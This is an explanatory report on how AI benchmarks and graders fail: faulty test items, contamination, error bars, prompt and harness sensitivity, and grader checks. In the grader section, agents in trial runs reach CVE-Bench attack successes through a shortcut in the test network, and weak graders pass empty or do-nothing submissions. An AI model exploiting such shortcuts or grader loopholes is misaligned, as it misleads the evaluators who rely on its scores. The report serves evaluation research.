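A benchmark can do well on that list and still contain broken items. OpenAI tried to prevent this with SWE-bench Verified. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers per task, and selected 500 for the new benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) audited 138 of those 500 tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found material faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

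In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one task is to make a tool read Python's type hints. Its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent of tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1 per cent had other faults.

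The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, all of which o3, one of its own models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Tests that reject correct work make models fail, so they are far more common in this sample than in the whole benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) converts the figure to about 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the full 500. If the engineers judged correctly, that is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362. Tests that reject correct work are probably rare among those, since o3 kept passing them, but tests that are too lenient may not be rare, because they would let o3 pass every time and so keep the task out of the audit.

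OpenAI at first recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time an automated filter checked the whole public set and models' attempts at the tasks, and flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4 per cent of the full set). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI's summary figure of about 30 per cent is much closer to an error rate for the whole benchmark, though it omits any faults the filter missed.

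Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed the same 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them, or 66 per cent. This figure differs from OpenAI's mostly because the two teams counted different things. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the main fault was in the grading software or the computing environment. Another 21 went into a miscellaneous group, mostly rewordings that fixed no defect. The remaining 212, or 29 per cent of the benchmark, had faults in the instructions or in what the tests covered, which is roughly what OpenAI had looked for. That total is similar to OpenAI's, but the two teams may have picked different tasks.

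Dan and colleagues also had a good test for repaired instructions. They gave each one to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the repair only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. If a competent programmer can't pass the tests using the instructions alone, the item measures something besides programming.

Problems written by experts can contain errors too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42 per cent of them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. In June, Epoch AI published a version with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and 12 removed,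 so the percentage here applies to the whole benchmark. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, so the errors had distorted claims about how much mathematics a model could do far more than claims about which model was best.

### Contamination

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97 per cent by September 2026. If the benchmark's 82 faulty tasks were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6 per cent. A model that scores 97 per cent fails 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Newer models may be better at using the conventions of the surrounding code to guess what the hidden tests require, or they may have seen the original repairs.

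Contamination is the exposure of a model to test material before the test, usually in its training data. It is the obvious alternative explanation for a high score on a public benchmark. OpenAI began to suspect it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software.

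OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each task, over 15 turns, to elicit anything they had memorized. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. This shows that the model had been exposed to the task, but not how much the exposure raised its score.

Tests of memory also need a baseline. In a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models gave the right file paths up to 76 per cent of the time for SWE-bench Verified and up to 53 per cent for files from outside the benchmark. Programmers name files in predictable ways, so the models may have guessed a good part of the SWE-bench paths they got right.

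New items give more direct evidence about the score. The evaluator writes them by the same method as the old ones, either after the model's training data ends or in private, and compares the model's scores on the two sets. The score should fall if the model was relying on memory, but it will also fall if the new items are harder. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) calls the contrast striking but attributes some of the gap to difficulty, because the designers of SWE-Bench Pro deliberately made its tasks longer and harder.

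A control model helps to separate difficulty from contamination. Suppose the control finished training before the old items were published, and it scores 50 per cent on them and 45 per cent on the new ones. It has seen neither set, so the new items are about five points harder. If the suspected model scores 80 and 60, difficulty may account for five points of the 20-point drop and contamination for the other 15. This assumes that the added difficulty lowers a score of 80 by as many points as a score of 50, so 15 is only a rough estimate.

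New items no longer test a model on unseen problems once its developers have trained on them. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists two coding benchmarks that keep adding tasks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live. The last public set from a third, LiveCodeBench Pro, covers July to September 2025, so anyone testing a 2026 model has to apply that benchmark's method to later programming contests.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, goes further by using 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, so that there was no solution to memorise. A model has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the problems had solutions by 29 October, all of them later than June 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model tested. Using open conjectures also changes what the test measures, because settling them takes far more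 than what most people mean by mathematical ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, although it had come close to a perfect score on the hardest tier of the corrected FrontierMath.

Private items stay fresh for longer, but outsiders cannot check them. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, which makes it hard for anyone else to find errors like those it found in 2026. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so those problems are not private in the usual sense when OpenAI's own models are tested.

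### Separating ability from model size

Faulty items and leaked answers may affect one benchmark and not another. If several benchmarks all claim to measure mathematical reasoning, combining them should cancel some of their separate faults, though not contamination that runs through all of them. Psychologists combine tests with factor analysis, which rests on this equation:

scores = loadings × factors + error

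A factor is a hidden quantity inferred from how scores rise and fall together. A loading is how strongly a test depends on a factor. The error term captures whatever is peculiar to one test, such as odd phrasing. If two maths benchmarks load heavily on the same factor and a history quiz does not, the analysis supports both convergent and discriminant validity.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this method misleads when the test-takers are language models. Models vary widely in size (the number of parameters that training adjusts), and larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. The analysis then finds one dominant factor on which every benchmark loads, and a researcher may mistake it for general ability when it largely tracks size. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found such a factor, which accounted for 65.6 per cent of the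 variance in their scores, and named it Artificial General Ability.

Computer scientists usually start instead with scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size or the amount of computation in its training. Ruan and colleagues' 2024 version first compresses many benchmark scores into a few "capabilities" with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most. This sets the error in the equation above to zero. If some models lose points on one benchmark because of an awkward answer format, the whole loss therefore enters the capability estimates, which then transfer less well to other benchmarks.

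Kearns's structured capabilities model keeps the error term and lets size influence each capability:

capability = weight × log(size) + the model's own deviation

adjusted score = loadings × capabilities + error

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of size adds the same amount. The adjustment to the scores accounts for lucky guesses and for scores flattening near the bottom and top of the scale. Models of the same size can differ in capability, and scores can differ even when capabilities are the same.

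Kearns fitted the structured model to results for 4,395 language models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for models that anyone can download. The results covered 19 sets of questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, on subjects from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The largest factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance in an ordinary factor model, but 41 per cent in the structured model, where the next two accounted for 36 and 14 per cent. In the structured model, the first factor loads most on simple counting and parsing, the second on common sense and sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of several steps.

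Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a dominant factor. His own comparisons suggest that the factor broke up because he adjusted the scores, not because he accounted for size. When he made the adjustment without including size, the three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same as when he included it. Size also explained only 47 per cent of the variation in the dominant factor, and a real general ability that grows with size would produce much the same results.

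Including size improved the model on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The version without size did slightly better on measures of fit alone.

Kearns also tested how well each method predicts. He left out one set of questions at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Using the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the omitted set, he worked out how those scores depend on the capabilities, and then predicted the top 20 per cent. The average squared errors, on the adjusted scale, were:

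| Method | Lowest 80% of scores | Top 20% of scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

For the top scores, the structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 sets of questions. But the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of it comes from a single set. Kearns makes a good case in principle for including both size and measurement error, but has only weak evidence so far that doing so predicts better. All 19 sets are multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, so nobody yet knows whether the capabilities he found extend to writing software or other practical work.

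### When prediction is enough

One objection is that a test need not measure what its name says as long as its score predicts something useful. If models that do well on an odd collection of puzzles reliably write better software, a buyer can choose by the score without knowing what the puzzles measure.

That is right for a decision like the buyer's, provided somebody has checked the prediction against the outcome itself. A company could record how many of each model's changes its programmers accept, and see whether the puzzle scores predict that number for models other than the ones that first suggested the link. The prediction also has to be for models and work similar to those in the check, and it will weaken if developers start training on the puzzles. The company can notice this if it repeats the comparison on its own code every few months.

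Predictions are less dependable for models stronger than any that people have checked, and these are often the models that matter most. All three of Kearns's methods made larger errors on the top scores than on the scores he had fitted them to, and the error from using size alone roughly doubled. An evaluator who can't explain why a score predicts an outcome can't anticipate when it will stop doing so. SWE-bench Verified was probably a fair guide while most failures came from models that could not repair the code. It became less reliable as faulty tests caused more of the remaining failures and models may have solved some of the tasks from memory.

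Sometimes there is no outcome to check a test against. A developer who claims that a model cannot help anyone attack a power grid should not wait for attacks to test the claim, so it has to rest on an argument about what the test items require and what they leave out. Tests with no correct answers, such as tests of a model's preferences, need the same kind of argument because accuracy is undefined for them.

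## How much would the score change if the test were run again?

An evaluator who repeats a test with the same items and the same set-up learns about its repeatability. Reproducibility is how well scores agree when something in the set-up changes, such as the laboratory, the harness, the provider or the wording of the prompt. A developer might get 70 per cent on the same test five days in a row, while an outside laboratory with its own harness gets 55. Repeating a test in one laboratory reveals only some of the sources of variation:

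| Source | Example | Does rerunning the same test reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | At temperatures above zero, the model picks its words partly at random | Yes |
| Numerical rounding | The server processes the request alongside other customers' requests | Yes |
| Items | Another 100 problems of the same kind | No |
| Prompt | The same instruction in other words | No |
| Harness | Software that discards the model's reasoning between steps | No |
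| Provider | A company that serves the model at lower numerical precision | No |
| Grader | A second grader that gives different verdicts | No |

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

A model often produces different text from the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

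According to Thinking Machines Lab, the same prompt can give different results on different runs mainly because the batch size changes. The batch size is the number of requests a server processes together, and it depends on how many other people are using the server. The software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which can slightly change the rounding. Many people attribute the differences to the unpredictable order in which a chip's cores finish, but a language model's calculations normally don't depend on that order. A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication gives identical results every time.

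These differences are tiny. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that they can change the chosen token only when the top two candidates are almost tied. But in a long chain of reasoning, one changed token can lead to a different argument and answer. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which batch size, the number and type of chips, and numerical precision all affected the accuracy of reasoning models.

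A random seed controls only the random choice of words, so fixing it does not help, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. The remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, but it runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. An evaluator who tests a model through a company's servers usually can't choose such software.

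Lowering the temperature also changes what the test measures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false items on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one. At the normal temperature, the model averages 67 per cent. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets every item right on which its chance was above one half, and its score rises to 75 per cent. That score varies less between runs, but it applies to a setting that the model's users may never choose.

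### The error bar on one score

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates. For a proportion *p* of correct answers on *n* independent items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 70 per cent on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, either side of the score, from 61 to 79 per cent. If evaluators kept drawing 100 new items from the same large pool and computing an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's average over the whole pool. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items.

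If the model makes *K* runs at each item, Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts:

variance of the mean score = (between-item variance + within-item variance/K)/n

The between-item variance reflects differences in difficulty, because the model may have a 95 per cent chance of passing one item and a 20 per cent chance of passing another. The within-item variance comes from luck in a single run, and it is the only part that more runs reduce.

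How much that helps depends on the relative size of the two parts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a particular curve, the beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*, fits models' success rates on individual items well. Under that distribution the two parts are equal. For a model that scores 70 per cent, each is 0.105, and the intervals are:

| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | 95% interval, in points |
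| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±7.0 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±6.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.4 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.0 |

Running 100 items any number of times gives no more precision than running 200 items once each. An evaluator with a budget of 500 runs gets much more precision from 500 different items, if that many exist, than from repeated runs on 100.

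An evaluator who treats five runs on each of 100 items as 500 independent answers would report an error bar of ±4.0 when the correct figure is ±7.0. Another common mistake is to run the whole benchmark several times and use the spread of the totals as the error bar. Every run uses the same items, so this spread leaves out all the variance between items. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals for this reason. The benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools).

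The formulas also assume that the items are independent, which is often untrue. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that cannot solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the ten versions provide much less information than ten separate problems. Clustered standard errors correct for this. The evaluator multiplies the deviations from the mean score for every pair of items in the same group and adds up the products. The evaluator then doubles the total, divides it by *n*² and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If a model tends to pass or fail whole groups together, most products are positive and the standard error grows. When Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 points to 1.62. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about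 588 passages of text, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Comparing two models

Suppose models A and B take the same 100 items. Both solve 68, only B solves another 10, only A solves 2, and neither solves the remaining 20, so B leads by 78 to 70. If an evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated and adds their variances, the difference is 8 ± 12 points, which is compatible with no difference. But that calculation ignores the fact that the models disagree on only 12 items, and B solves 10 of them.

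A paired comparison uses this information. The evaluator gives each item +1 if only B solved it, −1 if only A did and 0 otherwise, and then computes the standard error of those numbers. The difference is now 8 ± 6.6 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. In general,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

and the covariance is large when the two models find the same items hard. Miller calls the gain in precision "free", since it requires no extra runs, only the results for each item. Anyone who publishes only totals makes the calculation impossible for others.

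Repeated runs help much more when comparing two models on the same items than when measuring a single score. If both models find the same items hard, subtracting their scores cancels most of the between-item variance. The remaining variance comes mainly from random variation between runs on the same item, which averaging reduces. Wang measured this on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8, and pairing combined with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain is smaller where models behave more predictably. On a code-reasoning benchmark at a temperature of 0.2, Wang found that between-item differences still accounted for most of the variance after pairing.

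Before running a test, an evaluator can work out whether it has enough items for the question at hand. In Miller's example, the evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the variance of the paired differences is 1/9, the number of items needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/9)/0.03² ≈ 969

Leading benchmarks for agents often have fewer items than that, so small gaps at the top of their leaderboards may well be noise.

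### Accuracy on these items, or on items like them

All of these intervals assume that the items are a sample from a larger pool, which isn't always true. If a company has a fixed list of 100 forms that it wants software to process, performance on other forms is irrelevant, and only the variation between runs on the same form matters. With five runs per item, the model that scores 70 per cent then has an interval of ±2.8 points instead of ±7.0.

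The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own items, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to them. If an evaluator reports a single percentage without saying which of the two it measures, readers can't tell which error bar belongs to it.

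To estimate generalized accuracy, the report uses generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are common in other sciences but rare in AI testing. The simplest such model for right-or-wrong answers is

log(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ − dᵢ, where dᵢ ~ Normal(0, s²)

Here *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that AI model *j* solves item *i*, *aⱼ* is the AI model's ability and *dᵢ* is the item's difficulty. This is Rasch's formula with the added assumption that the difficulties are drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. "Mixed" refers to the combination of fixed abilities and random difficulties.

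The bell curve allows conclusions about items that nobody has written. Benchmark accuracy is the average of *pᵢⱼ* over the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is the average of *pᵢⱼ* over the whole curve. If an AI model has an ability of 1 and *s* is also 1, the model solves an item of average difficulty 73 per cent of the time. Its generalized accuracy is lower, at about 70 per cent, because an item that is harder than average reduces its chance of success by more than an item that is easier by the same amount increases it.

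Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but different error bars. Intervals were wider for generalized accuracy, which covers other items of the same kind, than for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the items in the test. As a result, some pairs of models that differed significantly on the GPQA-Diamond items did not differ significantly in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy and valid but wider than necessary for generalized accuracy. The generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) gave the narrowest intervals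 for generalized accuracy.

The mixed model can also show differences between tasks with the same average score. A set of the models scored about 83 per cent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On word problems about small tables, they tended to get a given question either always right or always wrong. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they more often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. More runs would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score. The difficulty estimates showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for these models, and that the question writers' own difficulty labels did little to predict which questions the models would fail.

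The GLMM's narrower intervals depend on its assumptions, such as the bell curve. Neither approach can fix a poor choice of items. If the items are a convenience sample, the "similar items" are only more questions that would be convenient to collect in the same way.

### Changing the prompt

Recent models still respond differently to different wordings of the same request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks for agents. It used 165 tasks from GAIA that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. It also used τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors.

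The team had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, then divided each model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording. In separate tests, the team made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent and changed the format of the data. Most models did nearly as well with the faults and new formats, but sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely between models. The newest models were generally only modestly better.

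The ratio may understate how much paraphrasing changes outcomes. If new wordings make an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the ratio is exactly 1, although 20 outcomes have changed. Rabanser and colleagues also cap the ratio at 1, so it includes losses from an unlucky paraphrase but not gains from a lucky one. Chance alone would therefore push the average ratio for a single wording a little below 1, even if that wording had no real effect.

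An evaluator can include the effect of wording in the error bar by running several paraphrases of each item, but must treat the paraphrases of one item as a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 study in which Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. An interval reported as ±9 points would then need to be between ±15 and ±22. Messing's analysis separates sources of variation such as the prompt and the judge, much as generalizability theory does for tests of people.

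Rankings can change along with scores. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties, the runtime and the judge among the factors that affect which agent ranks higher. An agent may appear better only because it suits the particular tasks in the test.

### Changing the harness

Changing the harness can affect a score far more than changing the wording. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model on the same private set of games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

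The 62.7 per cent came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives everything it needs to solve a game, but only the notes it writes carry over from one step to the next. The 99.9 per cent came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

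The two headline runs also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts. ARC Prize's full results make it possible to hold the effort constant:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Scores on the two harnesses differ by 36 points at the maximum reasoning setting and by about 80 at the low one, so no single correction converts scores from one harness to the other. On the Standard harness, the model also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize gives only one score per setting, and only repeated runs could show whether that result is due to chance.

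The two scores measure different things, so neither should be treated as a noisy measurement of the other. The Standard result estimates how well GPT-6 Astra plays when it has to manage its own memory through an interface that all models share, and ARC Prize considers it the like-for-like figure for comparing companies. The Provider Adapter result estimates how well the model plays with the tools its maker designed for it, which is closer to what an OpenAI customer could get and a better guide to what the model can do at its best. A shared interface can still put some models at a disadvantage, because a company may have trained its model to rely on reasoning that the interface discards. OpenAI had raised this point in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the score of an older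 model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses is a mistake that launch coverage made immediately. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that this coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The improvement is very large either way, but 37 points of the published gap came from differences in harness and effort.

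### Agents with the same average

A mean score can be precise without showing how an agent's results vary from one run to the next. Suppose two agents each average 70 per cent on ten tasks. The first solves the same seven tasks every time, so its owner can route the remaining three to a person. The second has a 70 per cent chance of solving each task, so its owner cannot know in advance which tasks to route. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for this reason that several runs per task should be a basic requirement of testing instead of an optional setting.

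Rabanser and colleagues, who also wrote that comment, measure the difference with a score called outcome consistency. They run each task five times, take the share of successes *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The result is 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if each task succeeds exactly half of the time. Calculated from the true success rates, the steady agent's score is 1 and the erratic agent's is 0.16.

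They found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, even though they set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it (reasoning models don't). Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than the team's overall measure of reliability (in the everyday sense), which combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

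An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1, which may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on this measure. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Using only five runs also tends to inflate the score. An agent that succeeds half of the time will often get the same result in four or five runs by luck, so its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0, and the erratic agent's is 0.33 instead of 0.16. If an agent scores low on five runs, its true consistency is therefore probably even lower.

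### At least one success, or success every time

Evaluators often report one of two other measures for agents. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

For the two agents above and five runs, the results are:

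| | Mean accuracy | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady agent | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Erratic agent | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |

Putting the mean accuracy into the formulas would give the wrong answer for the steady agent, because its chance of success is 100 per cent on seven tasks and zero on three. The evaluator has to compute each measure separately for each task and then average the results.

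A similar error can occur within a single task. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. Raising 0.7 to the fifth power gives 16.8 per cent, but this overestimates pass^5 on average because the 0.7 is uncertain. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain only successes. Ten runs form 252 such groups, and 21 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 21/252, or 8.3 per cent. The evaluator should count every valid run, because replacing only the failures with new attempts would bias all of these measures upwards.

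Pass@k suits tasks where a quick, reliable check can identify a successful attempt. A mathematician with proof-checking software, for example, needs only one correct proof in five attempts. Pass@k also suits some questions about danger, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once. It doesn't suit an agent that issues refunds unsupervised, which has to be right every time. If the agent has a 90 per cent chance of handling each request correctly, it will handle ten in a row without a mistake only 35 per cent of the time.

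## How do evaluators check that the automatic grader is right?

A grader can pass a run in which the model failed (a false pass) or fail a run in which the model succeeded (a false failure). The usual error bars don't account for these mistakes, because the formulas treat every verdict as correct. To find these mistakes, evaluators have to give the grader work whose quality is already known or compare its verdicts with those of people.

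### Typical mistakes of each kind of grader

| Grader | Typical false pass | Typical false failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match with a target answer | A lucky guess | "0.5" where the target is "1/2" |
| Search for the target in the text | A denial that mentions the target, or a list of every possible answer | A correct answer in other words |
| Unit tests (small programs that check code) | Code that breaks in a case no test covers | Correct code with a different function name |
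| Comparison of the final state of a database or website | Doing nothing, where the right result is no change | A correct result that the evaluator didn't foresee |
| Language model as judge | An empty reply, or a confident wrong answer | A correct answer that the judge doesn't recognise |

Unit tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, even though running the code makes them look objective. KernelBench, a benchmark that asks models to write fast programs for graphics chips, runs each program on random numbers and compares the output with a reference. It varied the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the arrays. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this limited testing overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Some inputs also can't distinguish a correct program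 from a wrong one. For example, the function relu turns every negative number into zero, so a program that always outputs zero passes every test that uses only negative inputs.

OpenAI points out that unit tests can also be too strict, like some in SWE-bench Verified, because programmers write them to check one particular change. String matching can similarly be too strict about answer formats. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Kydlíček and Gandenberger in which unstated assumptions about format lowered scores by 5.3 per cent.

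A language-model judge's mistakes are harder to predict. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the judge accepted an empty reply as correct wherever the target answer was "N/A".

### Control runs

Evaluators can test the grader with control runs, in which the reference solution must pass and an empty submission must fail. A plausible wrong submission should fail too, such as code with one deliberate bug or a reply that lists every possible answer. These runs take little compute, since they don't need a model.

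The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues includes checks of the automatic grader, and it distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. A task with a missing file violates this condition because even a very able agent fails it. Outcome validity means that the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent solved the task, so a grader that accepts broken code violates it.

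The team collected 17 widely used agent benchmarks and assessed ten of them. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38 per cent, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o at 35. This happened because 38 per cent of those tasks are impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing also produces. Of the retail tasks, 6 per cent are impossible requests.

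It is better to report scores on possible and impossible tasks separately, with the do-nothing score next to each. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would not fix the problem, because a real agent may wrongly grant some of the impossible requests.

Controls can also uncover false failures, but evaluators need to repeat the controls because tasks can break after release. In the section of OSWorld that tests use of the Chrome browser, 13 of 46 tasks broke after release because the websites changed, which lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points. A reference solution to one of these tasks would have passed at release and failed later.

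Suspiciously good results deserve the same attention as failures. When Zhu and colleagues revised CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack in trial runs because of a shortcut through the test network. Closing it reduced success rates by 10 points. For another type of attack, the grader searched a log for a command but didn't check that the database had executed it, which had inflated performance by 32.5 points.

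A later benchmark, *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026), follows the checklist by having a separate agent compute each score on hidden data, so the agent under test never runs its own grading code.

### A grader that changed what it was grading

A grader can give the right verdict the first time it runs and a wrong one if it runs again. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports such a case in τ-bench. The benchmark's grader records the state of the agent's database, resets the database and carries out the reference solution in it to get the correct final state. It then compares the two states but doesn't restore the agent's version. τ-bench's own software reads the verdict only once, so it is unaffected. Chen's harness scored each run again after the session had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution. As a result, an agent that said goodbye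 without doing anything passed the database check.

The provider did not offer fixed model versions, so Chen could not repeat the 4,320 runs and instead replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 tool outputs exactly. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third.

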